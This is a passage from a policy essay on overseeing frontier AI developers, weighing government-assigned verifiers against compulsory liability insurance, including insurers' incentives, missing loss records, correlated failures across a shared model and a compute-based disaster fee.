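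Lawmakers could keep the licences but stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. A similar fee could pay for verification, and the Commerce Department could assign the verifiers, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. According to Fathom, Anthropic's own policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. A developer might reasonably object to a verifier with weak security or little expertise, so the department would have to choose among qualified verifiers instead of drawing lots among all of them.

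### Insurers that stake their own money

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to examine the developer carefully and charge more for dangerous practices.

In earlier examples, a certifier suffered only if people noticed a failure, blamed the certifier and took their business elsewhere. An insurer loses money even if nobody blames it, as long as the victim has a valid claim against the developer. Its incentive to be accurate therefore does not depend on how well readers can judge its work.

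A published premium could also give readers more information than an opinion that a risk is "very low". Suppose an insurer charges $10 million a year to cover losses of up to $500 million. If it thought the chance of paying out the full amount was above 2% a year, it would expect to lose money. Readers would also need to see the exclusions, since an insurer can offer a low premium by not covering the most dangerous events.

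Supporters add that an insurer may care about harms that its customers would ignore. In an example from the Institute for Law and AI, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that. A company that insures most of the street saves money whenever a fire does not spread, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

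Insurers are poorly placed to do this for AI at present. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often cannot see which models a customer uses, how it governs them or whether its claimed safeguards exist. An insurer in that position needs its own certifier, which would at least work for someone who loses money if the certifier is too lenient.

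Insurers also lack records of past losses. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the same shortage held back cyber insurance, because companies often kept attacks quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours, but the government's annual report to Congress would contain only anonymous, combined information, so insurers would still not learn which developers had the most incidents.

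Even good records of ordinary accidents would be little help in judging the risk of catastrophes. Like any other certifier, an insurer that underestimates a rare disaster can go years without finding out, and it may take the lack of claims as proof of its skill.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If 1,000 companies each have a separate 1% chance of a loss every year, their insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set premiums to match. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and one flaw would harm them all, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then face 1,000 claims at once. In AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but cannot price a failure that spreads through a widely used model.

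The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of property damage, twice what an insurer with a $500 million limit would cover. In a $10 billion disaster, that insurer would bear only 5% of the harm, so it would have little reason to prevent the rest.

Some insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Tech Policy Press cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Compulsory insurance could therefore leave developers unable to find an insurer, or with policies that exclude the worst events.

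The government could get around the limits of private insurance by covering the largest losses itself. Cristian Trout, who has since joined the AI Underwriting Company, proposed a compulsory fee on every large training run, which would rise with the computing power used and help cover disasters (Trout, 2024). If the fee depended only on computing power, careful and reckless developers would pay the same for training runs of the same size, so readers could not tell from it which ones to trust. To charge them different fees, the government would need someone to examine them and judge how dangerous their work was.
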